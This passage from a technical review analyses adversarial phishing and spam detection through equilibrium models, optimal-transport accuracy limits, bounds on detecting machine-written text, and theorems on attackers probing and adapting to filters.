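If the detector uses a fixed rule, the attacker sends the most rewarding message that gets through. The defender then wants to flag that message and stop flagging the ones the attacker has given up, because those flags now only cause false alarms. The attacker then goes back to those messages. This cycle ends as it does for the driver and the warden, with both sides choosing at random.

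With 1,000 possible messages, the defender could randomise among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that it needs only the 1,001 rules that flag every message whose reward to the attacker is at or above some threshold. The proof starts from the fact that payoffs depend only on how often the detector flags each message. At equilibrium, the detector flags a more rewarding message at least as often as a less rewarding one, because otherwise the attacker would always prefer the more rewarding one. The defender can produce any such pattern by picking a threshold at random.

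The attacker must get the same expected payoff from every message in the mix, so extra risk must cancel any extra reward. If one message's reward is 0.2 higher than another's and the penalty for being caught is 1, the detector flags that message 20 percentage points more often.

### The contested messages

Call a message contested if the detector sometimes flags it and sometimes lets it through. The defender would only leave this to chance if both choices paid the same. Flagging v saves c_d whenever it is an attack and costs c_fa whenever it is normal, so

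p × α(v) × c_d = (1 − p) × P_N(v) × c_fa

where α(v) is the share of attacks that use v. Rearranged, this is the attacker's equilibrium mix:

α(v) = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (c_fa ÷ c_d) × P_N(v)

So the attacker sends each contested message at its frequency in normal mail, scaled up by the same factor. If one contested message is twice as common as another in normal mail, the attacker sends it twice as often.

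The probability that a contested message is an attack follows directly:

p α(v) ÷ [p α(v) + (1 − p) P_N(v)] = c_fa ÷ (c_fa + c_d)

The right-hand side contains neither v nor the base rate. Every contested message is equally likely to be phishing, at the probability where blocking and delivering it give the defender the same expected loss. Studying its content more closely can't help, because the attacker has already adapted so that the measured features carry no further information about whether it is phishing.

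With a base rate of 1%, a false alarm cost of 4 and a cost of being caught of 1, α(v) is 99 × 4 = 396 times P_N(v). The attacker's shares can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1/396 of normal messages, or about 0.25%, can be contested. Four in five contested messages are attacks.

To see the resulting error rates, suppose the attacker has three versions of a message. The rewards are averages per message sent, and they are small because most recipients ignore phishing.

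| Version | Reward | Normal mail that looks the same | How often the detector flags it | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.5 | 0.1% | 30% | 39.6% |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.1% | 10% | 39.6% |
| Mild | 0.2 | 1% | never | 20.8% |

Each version earns the attacker 0.2 on average. The detector flags 0.04% of normal mail but misses 84% of attacks. Its accuracy is 99.1%, compared with 99% for a detector that flags nothing.

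The detector still helps, because without it the attacker would earn 0.5 per message. It mainly makes the bold version unprofitable, which the error rates don't show. If it always flagged both the bold and the moderate version, it would flag five times as much normal mail, and the attacker would still earn 0.2 by sending only the mild one. How well the defender can do depends on whether some version that still works looks like a lot of normal mail, as the mild one does here.

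A defender who uses the equilibrium detector does no worse than at equilibrium, even if the attacker plays badly or finds out the odds. This is because the false alarm term doesn't depend on what the attacker does, so the game has the same equilibria as one in which the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. In such a game, the equilibrium strategy also gives the best worst case. The filter of Brückner and colleagues has no such guarantee if the sender deviates from equilibrium.

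The claim that more study can't help applies only to features the attacker knows about and can control. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a defender who adds a second signal for detecting network intruders. The signal raised the defender's payoff while the attacker was unaware of it, but most, though not all, of the gain disappeared once the attacker knew. In email, a record of whether an address has written to the recipient before should stay useful longer, since a phisher can't easily fake it.

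### When a blocked attacker earns nothing

Dritsoula and colleagues point out a serious problem with applying this result to email. In their game, the attacker keeps the reward R(v) even when the detector flags the message. That makes sense for fake news or a malicious app, which does its damage before anyone removes it. But if a filter blocks an email, the recipient never sees it and the spammer earns nothing.

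*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) fixes this by letting the attacker gain any amount U^u(v) from an undetected message and lose any amount U^d(v) on a detected one. For blocked email, U^d is zero. The paper also drops the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's aims. The attacker is one of several types, such as a password thief or an invoice fraudster, and the defender knows only how likely each type is.

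For each type i, the defender settles on an amount G_i, the most that this attacker can earn on average. The detector then flags each message just often enough to enforce all of these limits:

π(v) = the largest, over all types, of [U^u_i(v) − G_i] ÷ [U^u_i(v) + U^d_i(v)], or zero if that is negative

With one type of attacker, and when flagged email is blocked, the probability of flagging a message v reduces to 1 − G ÷ U^u(v), where G is the attacker's expected gain per message and U^u(v) is the gain if v goes undetected. If the defender lets the attacker earn $100 per message, the detector should flag a message worth $500 to the attacker 80% of the time and one worth $125 20% of the time. It never flags a message worth under $100. A lower G means smaller losses but more false alarms, and the equilibrium G balances the two.

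In the three-version example, with the false-alarm penalty still at 4, the attacker gets 0.3 per message under these payoffs instead of 0.2. An attacker who is caught now loses only the message, so detection deters less. The detector flags the bold version 40% of the time and never flags the others. It blocks the same 0.04% of normal mail as before and misses 68% of the attacks.

The contested-message result changes only slightly. By the same reasoning as above, and with one type of attacker, the probability that a contested message is an attack becomes

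C_fa ÷ (C_fa + U^u + U^d)

which is 4 ÷ 4.5, or 89%, for the bold version. This probability can now differ between messages, because a more damaging attack justifies blocking on weaker evidence. But it still depends only on what is at stake, and the defender is still indifferent between blocking and delivering.

The defender has to find only one number per type of attacker, however many possible messages there are. A set of labelled messages is enough to do this, provided that the defender can specify how much each one would benefit the attacker and harm the defender. The defender doesn't need to know in advance the base rate, the mix of attacker types or what normal mail looks like. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the probability of finding exactly the best G approaches 1 exponentially as the set grows, at a rate that depends on the problem.

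An illustration of the method uses 284,807 card payments and replaces the real frauds with an imagined fraudster who adapts. The fraudster gains the amount of a payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise, and a false alarm costs the bank a fixed fraction of the payment. When that fraction is 0.6%, the detector flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time, which leaves the fraudster about €70 on average. When it is 7.4%, the detector flags the payment about 10% of the time and leaves about €630. So the fraudster's income depends heavily on a cost that a bank may know only roughly.

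### When a second detector helps

In these models the defender can invent any rule, but a company that buys or trains detectors usually has to choose among a few finished ones. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) considers a defender with two detectors, who can use one or pick between them at random for each message.

If a defender can efficiently learn a detector from examples, an attacker can provably learn a copy, or surrogate model, efficiently from the detector's decisions. In theory, this holds for any kind of detector. If the defender picks at random between two detectors, the best copy is imperfect, and its error is largest when the defender uses each detector half the time.

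The best strategy for a defender with two detectors depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for one message that a particular detector lets through, and the defender should use each detector half the time, even if one is clearly more accurate. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker alters many messages without picking out one that is known to pass, and the defender should usually use only the more accurate detector, unless the other is much harder to manipulate. Vorobeychik and Li suggest that ordinary spam is closer to an indiscriminate attack and spear phishing, which is aimed at chosen people, to a targeted one. If language models make it easy to tailor every message, more phishing may become targeted.

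Even against targeted attacks, choosing at random between two detectors helps little when both are accurate. If they disagree on a share Δ of messages, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ ÷ 2. Two detectors with error rates of 1% and 2% can disagree on at most 3% of messages, so the attack still succeeds at least 98.5% of the time. A less accurate pair that disagreed on 30% would cut this to 85%, but would make many more mistakes on ordinary mail. The calculation assumes that the second detector catches the attacker's message as often as the two disagree in general. For messages designed to evade detection, the true rate may be higher or lower.

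Vorobeychik and Li found the same trade-off on the Enron emails. They trained two detectors on separate halves of the features and switched between them at random. This made the detector harder to copy when there was little training data. With more data, the two detectors became more alike and the advantage shrank.

### What the owner of a transformer would have to know

| Model | What its owner must know | Could the owner of a transformer-based detector know it? |
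|---|---|---|
| Brückner and Scheffer; Brückner and colleagues | What changes cost the sender; a fixed list of features whose weights the detector adds up | The cost, probably not. The features exist only in the last layer, if at all |
| Dritsoula and colleagues | Base rate, false alarm cost, reward of each message, cost of being caught, share of normal mail at each reward | The mail figures, yes. The reward and the cost of being caught, only roughly |
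| Roussillon and Loiseau | The types of attacker, and what each labelled message would gain or cost | Roughly |
| Vorobeychik and Li | How often the two detectors disagree, and whether attacks are targeted | The disagreement, yes. The kind of attack, partly |

The penalty on the attacker's changes, ρ_s, is the hardest to estimate. Brückner and colleagues tested different values on the newest part of their training mail. The choice made almost no difference there, although it mattered on later mail, so they set ρ_s by hand. Mail from before the attacker adapts contains little information about how far the attacker could go.

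The models based on rewards don't need this number, or the probability of each possible spam message, which the 2004 calculation needs. To set the thresholds, the owner needs only the share of normal mail at each level of reward. A large provider could estimate that from its own traffic if it could judge how much a message would earn a phisher. A transformer might help, because judging what a message asks for and how convincingly it asks takes more than counting words. The estimate would still need data on how often people fall for each kind of message and how much they lose.

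All of these models also assume a fixed number of attacks, but a phisher who can produce messages for almost nothing can send more. If the detector limits the attacker's payoff to 0.2 per message, an attacker who sends ten times as many messages earns ten times as much. In the example, this raises the base rate from 1% to about 9%, and contested messages can match up to 2.5% of normal mail instead of 0.25%. The defender can respond by flagging more messages, but much of the added harm would fall on legitimate senders.

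## Upper limits on accuracy that hold for every detector

The equilibrium models require figures that a detector's owner can know only roughly, such as how much a delivered message earns the attacker. Other results set a minimum on the errors of every possible detector, however large its model, without using these figures. This minimum depends only on which messages a phisher could send and how often legitimate senders send the same ones.

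### Two senders, one message

Suppose a manager writes to an employee from a private address and asks in one line whether they are free. A phisher posing as the manager sends the same line, also from an unfamiliar address. If the detector flags the line, it blocks the manager, and if it doesn't, the phisher gets through. Flagging the line at random 30% of the time blocks the manager 30% of the time and misses the phisher 70% of the time. Because the two inputs are identical, the two error rates add up to 100% for any detector, however good its model is.

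A phisher's message still counts as phishing when its text is harmless, because the sender's intent makes it phishing. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) discusses two ways of counting errors on altered inputs. Some researchers label an altered input by what it has become, so a picture of a 3 redrawn as a 7 counts as a 7, and a perfect classifier makes no errors. Pydi and Jog keep the original label, which suits phishing because changing the text does not change the sender's intent.

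Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned the argument about identical inputs into a theorem. Their attacker receives an example from one of two equally common classes and may replace it with any member of a set, which for phishing is the set of reachable messages. Two examples from different classes are indistinguishable if their sets share a member. Now pair off as much of one class with the other as possible, using each example once and pairing only indistinguishable ones. Every pair costs any detector at least one error, so

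minimum average error = ½ × (largest share of each class that has a partner)

The paper states this in terms of optimal transport, the theory of matching one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty is 0 for matching two indistinguishable examples and 1 for any other match, so the smallest total is the share of examples that can't be matched to an indistinguishable one. The pairing sets a minimum number of errors for any detector. The harder part of the proof is showing that some detector reaches this minimum.

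Pydi and Jog give a shorter proof of a very similar theorem, for an attacker who can move any example by a distance of at most ε. This attacker can make a phishing example and a legitimate one indistinguishable if they are at most 2ε apart, by moving each halfway toward the other. If ε is large enough that all phishing and legitimate examples can be paired in this way, no detector does better than guessing.

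### When only the phisher moves

In both papers the attacker can alter both classes, but a phisher can't rewrite other people's mail. The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues covers this case too, because it allows almost any choice of reachable sets. If each legitimate message can only stay as it is, a phishing message can pair with a legitimate one only if the phisher could send that very message. Write M for the largest share of phishing that has a partner when each legitimate message serves only once. Then

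minimum average error = M ÷ 2

highest balanced accuracy = 1 − M ÷ 2

A phisher who moves alone has to move twice as far to do the same damage, because the legitimate message no longer comes halfway.

Because each legitimate message serves only once, phishers can push the limit down far only if they can imitate a large part of what legitimate senders write. Suppose every phisher can imitate one common kind of delivery notice perfectly, and nothing else. If those notices make up 2% of legitimate mail, M is 2% and a detector can reach a balanced accuracy of 99% by flagging all of them.

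The phisher also doesn't need to know anything about the detector. Turning each phishing message into its partner causes the same minimum number of errors for any detector, so keeping the detector secret doesn't raise the limit on accuracy. But the phisher does need to know what legitimate mail looks like and copy its different kinds in the right proportions, which is probably hard for one criminal.

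### A detector that cannot pass 70%

Suppose half of all phishing messages are plain requests, which the phisher can reword into any ordinary message that has no link to an unfamiliar site. The other half need such a link to work, and 10% of legitimate messages also contain one.

In a sample of 100 phishing messages and 100 legitimate ones, each of the 50 plain phishing requests can be paired with a different one of the 90 ordinary messages. Only 10 legitimate messages can be paired with the 50 phishing messages that contain links, so 40 of those are left over. That makes 60 pairs, so M is 60%, the minimum average error is 30% and the highest possible balanced accuracy is 70%.

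A detector that flags every unfamiliar link reaches this limit. It misses the 50 plain requests and wrongly flags 10 legitimate messages, for an average error rate of 30%. Even a trillion-parameter model that reads the full text can't do better, as long as phishers can reword plain requests this freely. If the phishers who need links no longer needed them, all 100 phishing messages would have partners, and balanced accuracy would fall to 50%.

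The limit rises if the detector measures something the phisher can't copy. Suppose 80% of legitimate messages of each kind come from an address that has written to the recipient before, and no phisher can use such an address. Only 18 ordinary messages and 2 with links are available as partners, so M falls to 20% and the highest balanced accuracy rises to 90%. But the detector that achieves this flags every message from an unfamiliar address, including a fifth of legitimate mail, so no company could use it.

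### When 1% of mail is phishing

The limits so far assume that the two classes are equally common. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, extend the theorem to unequal shares, and the pairing argument still works. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are phishing and 9,900 are legitimate. The 50 plain phishing requests have 8,910 possible partners and the 50 with links have 990, so every phishing message can be paired with a different legitimate one. Any detector makes at least one error per pair, so at least 100 in total. A detector that flags nothing makes exactly 100.

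| Detector | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail flagged | Errors in 10,000 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Flags unfamiliar links | 50 | 990 | 1,040 | 70% |
| Flags unfamiliar senders | 0 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 90% |

The detector with the best balanced accuracy makes the most errors. Flagging unfamiliar links catches 50 phishing messages but blocks 990 legitimate ones, so flagging nothing does less harm unless a missed phishing message is at least about 20 times as harmful as a blocked legitimate one. The ratio may well be that high if the phisher is after a payroll account, but it is unlikely to be if the filter deletes the mail it blocks and some of that mail contains contracts.

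If blocking a legitimate message is as bad as missing a phishing one, a detector should flag messages with a given signal only if more of them are phishing than legitimate. In the example, that requires fewer than about 0.5% of legitimate messages to carry the signal. If 0.1% did, flagging it would block 10 legitimate messages and catch 50 phishing ones, leaving about 60 errors and raising accuracy from 99% to 99.4%.

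Randomising the detector's decisions doesn't help in this setting. In the equilibrium models, the defender gained by randomising so that it flagged lucrative messages more often than mild ones. Here every missed phishing message counts the same, and Pydi and Jog prove under fairly general conditions that the best fixed rule does as well as any random mixture of rules.

### Signals that a phisher can erase

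Bhagoji and colleagues also work out the limit when each signal is a number with bell-shaped noise. Suppose a detector measures eleven independent signals, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ten are weak, perhaps details of wording, and average 0.5 in phishing and −0.5 in legitimate mail. The eleventh is strong and averages 1.5 and −1.5. The phisher can lower each signal by up to 1.

| Detector | Average error if nobody adapts | Average error if the phisher adapts |
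|---|---|---|
| Uses all eleven signals | 1.5% | 40% |
| Uses only the strong signal, with a threshold set for an adaptive phisher | 9.1% | 15.9% |

No detector can get its error rate below 15.9% against this phisher. The weak signals are useful on unaltered mail, but the phisher can erase them completely, so the best detector against this phisher ignores them. A detector trained in the normal way uses them because they improve its score on past mail, and it misses 79% of the altered phishing. The detector that ignores the weak signals is the better choice only if the chance that the phisher adapts is above about 24%.

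### How far apart two kinds of mail are

After the phishers have rewritten their messages, the share of phishing without a partner equals the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of mail. TV is a number from 0 to 1. To find it, look for the set of messages whose share of phishing exceeds its share of legitimate mail by the most, and take that difference. The messages a detector flags are one such set, so

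share of phishing caught − false positive rate ≤ TV

for every detector. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% catches at most 10.1% of phishing.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this inequality to ask whether software can tell text by language models from text by people. They state the limit as an AUROC, which stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen message of the kind it looks for a higher score than a randomly chosen one of the other kind, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The curve plots the share caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The inequality keeps it below a line that starts at TV and rises to 1, and the area under that line gives

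AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of machine text with a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89, so human and machine text that overlap by only about a tenth can still be too similar for a school that wants to accuse students of cheating.

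The ceiling can also be higher than any detector can reach. In the example with unfamiliar links, M is 60%, so TV after rewriting is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.82. But the mail in that example differs only in whether it has an unfamiliar link, so the best possible AUROC is 0.70. Sadasivan and colleagues show that for any kind of human text there is some machine text for which the formula is exact, but not that it is always exact.

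### Machine-written and phishing are different questions

The inequality holds for any two kinds of text, including phishing and legitimate mail. The rest of the argument by Sadasivan and colleagues applies less easily to phishing. They expect TV to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, and in their small experiments, larger versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced text closer to human text. But a phishing message has to get something out of the recipient, such as a password, even if it imitates human writing perfectly.

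Many legitimate senders now use language models to write their email, and some phishers write their own. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore make mistakes if used to detect phishing. If 60% of phishing and 30% of legitimate mail were machine-written, it would miss 40% of the phishing and flag 30% of the legitimate mail, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. Its accuracy would fall further as more office workers used language models to write email.

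Such a detector doesn't exist either. When Sadasivan and colleagues used another model to paraphrase machine-written text, one detector's detection rate fell from 100% to 60%, with the false positive rate held at 1%.

### Twenty messages instead of one

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit on accuracy for one text is a poor guide to the limit for many. For example, if a social media account's posts are independent and all come from the same source, the distance between the two possible sources, measured over all the posts together, grows with every post and approaches 1, unless the sources are identical. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), also calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the number of texts and their length.

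By the same reasoning, it is better to judge a whole phishing campaign than each message separately. If the TV is 0.1 per message, it can be as high as 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88, for 20 independent messages, which would raise the AUROC ceiling from 0.595 to about 0.99.

This is a ceiling, and how close a detector gets to it depends on how phishing and legitimate mail differ. If a phrase occurs in 10% of phishing messages and never in legitimate ones, the chance that it appears at least once in 20 phishing messages is 88%. This is the favourable case in *On the variational distance of independently repeated experiments*. If the phrase instead occurs in 55% of phishing messages and 45% of legitimate ones, the kind of pair that *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) uses for the unfavourable case, TV is again 0.1. But then an average of 11 out of 20 phishing messages contain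 the phrase, compared with 9 out of 20 legitimate ones, and the legitimate batch often has the higher count by chance.

| Messages from one campaign | AUROC ceiling | Best AUROC, phrase only in phishing | Best AUROC, phrase slightly more common in phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 530 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

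Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved that the distance for single messages does not determine the distance for n messages. In the worst case, the highest possible distance for n messages is about √n times the lowest. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) confirms that both the highest and lowest values can occur even when all the messages come from the same distribution. By the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues, 530 messages are always enough for an AUROC of 0.99 when the TV for single messages is 0.1.

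They also tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. A simple classifier that counts words had an AUROC of 0.73 on single passages and 0.97 on pairs of passages from the same source. The AUROC rose as expected, but by too much for the second passage alone to explain. If 0.73 were the best possible AUROC for one passage, the same mathematics would limit two independent passages to about 0.96. Either the single-passage classifier missed useful information, or the pairs weren't independent.

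### What this means for a phishing campaign

The campaign of 1 June 2026 reached more than 67,000 people in under three hours, an average of over six messages a second. A provider that saw all of them would have had 20 messages after about three seconds and 530 in less than a minute and a half. But the messages went to more than 42,000 organisations, fewer than two each on average. A company running its own filter would have been judging single messages, so only a provider that pools mail across its customers could have used the extra evidence.

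The provider also has to work out which messages belong together. This is easy if they share a domain or link, but hard if the phisher uses a new address and a new pretext for each recipient. Business email compromise may have only one target, so the provider has nothing to pool.

The assumption that messages are independent is a bigger problem. The wording of twenty copies of one text contains no more evidence than the wording of a single copy, although the copying itself is a clue. Chakraborty and colleagues allow for partial dependence, where messages come in clusters and each resembles the earlier ones in its cluster to a degree ρ between 0 and 1. At a TV of 0.1, this version of their formula requires about 670 messages if they are independent and about 67,000 if they come in clusters of ten with ρ = 0.05. With the same clusters and ρ = 0.06, it gives no guarantee for any number of messages.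 Their conclusion that detection is always possible with enough samples therefore relies on weak dependence, which may not hold for messages that one model writes from one set of instructions. The formula may also be much stricter than necessary.

Legitimate senders also send many similar messages. A shop that sends 10,000 receipts may put a link in every one, though only 10% of legitimate mail contains an unfamiliar link. A detector that treated the shop's messages as independent draws from all legitimate mail would mistake the shop for a phisher. Phishing campaigns should therefore be compared with legitimate mailings, and the distance between those could be larger or smaller than a calculation from single messages suggests.

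A high AUROC also does not guarantee few false alarms. In the unfavourable case, a detector that is given 530 messages and sets its threshold halfway still misclassifies about 1% of campaigns and 1% of legitimate mailings. If 1% of all mailings are phishing, about half of the mailings it flags are harmless.

### What limits a phisher's rewriting

All these limits depend on which messages the attacker can reach. Much of the research on fooling classifiers assumes that the attacker can change an input only slightly, for instance by altering an image so little that nobody notices. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers rarely face this restriction. A phishing victim never sees an original to compare the message with, so a completely different message that steals the same password suits the phisher just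 as well. The similarity score that Benfield and colleagues use to keep rewrites close to the original is therefore only a stand-in for whether a rewrite still works as phishing.

Gilmer and colleagues list more realistic restrictions, and two of them together describe phishing fairly well. The message must contain some payload, and it must not look suspicious to a person. The phisher can change the invented situation and the cues that push the reader to comply almost at will. The requested action and some means of taking it have to survive, so they are the natural candidates for conserved features. How much persuasiveness a rewrite loses has to be measured in trials on people. This loss matters for the limit because a version that nobody falls for isn't really reachable.

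A phisher can also delay the request, as usually happens in business email compromise. The first message can then look like almost any short note between colleagues, so the accuracy limit for a detector that reads only its wording is probably close to 50%. The request has to come later in the conversation, which gives a detector that reads the whole exchange another chance to catch the attack.

### Why nobody has measured the limit

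Nobody appears to have measured M or the distance after rewriting for real email. Comparing how often each possible text occurs in the two kinds of mail is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴¹⁰ messages of 300 tokens, and no collection contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Sadasivan and colleagues call it extremely challenging to estimate the true distance from a sample. To compare GPT-2 models, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and measured the distance between sequences of groups. Merging tokens can hide differences but can't create them, so the true distance is at least as large as the one they measured, and a small measured distance doesn't show that detection is impossible.

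A detector's error rates also give only a lower bound on the distance between phishing and legitimate mail. The RoBERTa detector had a 1.63% false negative rate and a 5.13% false positive rate, so the distance on its test set was at least 0.93 before any attacker adapted to the detector. After an attack succeeds against one detector, another might still tell the two kinds of mail apart.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for images. They took 2,000 pictures from each of two classes, such as handwritten 3s and 7s, measured the distance between every picture in one class and every picture in the other, and used a standard program to find the largest pairing. Networks trained to withstand the attack were less accurate than the limit allows, and the gap grew as the attacker became stronger, until training stopped working altogether. If phishing detectors behave similarly, they will also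 fall short of their theoretical limit.

The same calculation for email would involve four million pairs of messages. For each pair, someone would have to judge whether a phisher could send the legitimate message instead and still achieve the phishing message's goal, and no simple measure of distance between texts can replace that judgment. Legitimate mail is also private, and the public collections are old or come from unusual sources such as one energy company. Even with good data, a sample of a few thousand messages would contain few close matches. The calculation would miss matches that exist in the full stream of mail, so the calculated limit on accuracy would be too high.

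A provider could make a rougher estimate from its own traffic by sorting legitimate mail according to the traits that phishers find hardest to avoid or fake, such as an unfamiliar sender or a request for payment, and counting how much falls into each category, as in the example with links. The resulting limit would apply only to detectors that rely on those categories alone, because a detector that reads the text might still find differences between phishing and legitimate mail within a category.

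## Repeated play: guarantees for a detector that keeps retraining

The limits on accuracy describe the best possible detector, but a provider doesn't know in advance which detector that is, and attackers don't know which detector the provider is running. Both have to learn from what gets through, and there are theorems about how fast each can learn.

### How many test messages an attacker needs

Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can send any other message to a test account to see whether it arrives. The attacker tries to get the blocked message delivered with as few changes as possible, which requires learning much less about the filter than copying it would.

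If the filter adds up word weights, the attacker can start from the delivered message and turn it back into the spam message one word at a time, keeping each step that still passes. The attacker then tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single new one. When no further step or swap works, the result has at most twice as many changes as the passing version with the fewest changes. If a version with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would lower the spam score more than the two least useful changes in the current version combined, so the search would have found that swap. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words. Learning the filter completely is much harder, since even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete.

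To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy model, which also adds up word weights but calculates them differently. The table gives medians over up to 1,000 runs, except in the last column.

| Filter | Words the attacker may change | Changes needed | Test messages | Test messages, worst run |
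|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The search never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. The table leaves out the runs where the search failed to start, which were 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the others, but a different pair of starting messages would probably have fixed that. The attacker of 1 June 2026 sent about six messages a second. At that rate, 10,000 test messages take less than half an hour and 261,000 take about twelve hours. The filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, far more than a provider would accept, and a more lenient filter should be easier to get past.

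Nobody has proved a similar count for transformers. The proof relies on each change having the same effect on the score whatever else the message contains, and in a transformer the effect of a word depends on its neighbours. For arbitrary rules the count can be exponential. For example, if a filter delivers only two of all possible messages and the attacker knows one of them, finding the other takes luck or a brute-force search. Vorobeychik and Li's proof that attackers can copy learnable detectors doesn't establish a similar count for transformers either, because a copy that agrees with the detector on almost all ordinary mail could still be wrong about the message the attacker wants to send.

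The absence of that proof is not very reassuring, though, because a phisher who can reword messages with almost no effort can use any version that reaches the inbox and still fools the recipient.

### Rules for senders who react

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the defender's side. The defender publishes a rule, and each sender may then change their message at a cost. A sender gains 2 by being accepted instead of rejected, so they make the change if it costs less than 2. The main theorem covers costs that the paper calls separable:

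cost of changing x into y = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which measures how much a sender gives up by sending a given message instead of the most lucrative one. A sender who leaves out the link to a fake login page gives up a lot.

With such costs, the best rule is to accept every message whose c₂ is at least some threshold s. Any rule lets in exactly those senders for whom the accepted message with the lowest c₂ is worth sending, so accepting every message with a higher c₂ lets in no one else. The defender therefore only has to learn s from labelled examples. With enough of them, the rule's accuracy against senders who react comes within any chosen margin of the best that any rule could achieve.

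By the paper's formula, getting within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million labelled messages, and getting within 0.1 points takes almost seven billion. If 1% of messages are phishing, a five-point margin is useless, because a detector that flags nothing is already 99% accurate. The formula covers the worst case, so real data may require far fewer messages.

Separable costs model an attacker with a language model fairly well, because they depend on how useful the final message is, not on how much of the original remains. If the cost is instead the distance between the original and final messages, as in many other models, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard in general.

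Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses ten times as much by lowering the number of links or phone numbers by one standard deviation as by raising the word count by one standard deviation. A spammer who gains 2 by evading detection could raise the word count by 20 standard deviations, or lower the number of links by two, before the loss outweighed the gain. The method beat a standard linear classifier once spammers adapted even a little, including when the assumed losses were wrong. The spammers were simulated, and Hardt and colleagues call their loss figures "rather arbitrary".

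The model also lets honest senders adapt. A bank's real password notice can closely resemble the email a phisher would want to send, so the threshold may block it unless the bank rewrites it. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) object in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* that a spam filter shouldn't depend on honest people changing their emails to get past it, and they let only spammers adapt.

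### Learning one message at a time

The provider in the model of Dong and colleagues doesn't know what changes cost the spammers or what they would have written without a filter. It deploys a linear filter, sees one message, learns whether it was spam and adjusts the filter. The measure of success is the Stackelberg regret:

[total loss of the filters used] − [total loss of the best fixed filter, had spammers reacted to that one]

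For n messages and d features, the regret grows at most in proportion to √d × n^(3/4) when spammers send a fixed share of the mail. The regret per message therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With 1,000 features and 1% spam, and ignoring constants, the limit is about 0.04 per message after five billion messages, the number Microsoft screens in a day. If each missed spam message counts as a loss of 1, that limit is higher than the average loss from delivering everything, which is only 0.01 per message. Lowering the limit to 0.001 would take more than 5,000 years of Microsoft's mail, though the filter may do much better than the limit.

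The proof also assumes that the spammer's penalty for changing a message grows with the size of the change, as it does when the penalty is the square of the distance. If some change lowers the score and carries no penalty, the spammer in the model can always gain by pushing it further, so no best response exists. Rewording without a penalty comes close to this case, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

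### How mistakes grow with the number of rewrites

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, replace distances with a list, for each message, of at most Δ versions that its sender could send instead. The provider has a set H of candidate rules, one of which never makes a mistake even when senders react to it. The provider tries to find that rule while making as few mistakes as possible.

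If senders don't rewrite their messages, the provider can follow the majority of the remaining rules and discard those that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of them, so a million rules allow at most 19 mistakes. When senders react, this method can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose an honest sender can choose among Δ wordings, and each rule delivers a different one and blocks the rest. The sender could satisfy any single rule, but the majority rejects every wording. The provider blocks the sender each time and can't discard any rule, because each would have worked by itself.

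Ahmadi and colleagues fix this by delivering a version whenever at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules would. If a phishing message gets through, all the rules that would deliver that version are wrong. If the provider blocks an honest sender, then each of the sender's Δ + 1 possible messages, counting the original, had the support of less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules. At least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules must therefore reject all of them, and those rules are wrong. Every mistake removes at least that share, so

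number of mistakes ≤ (Δ + 2) × ln |H|

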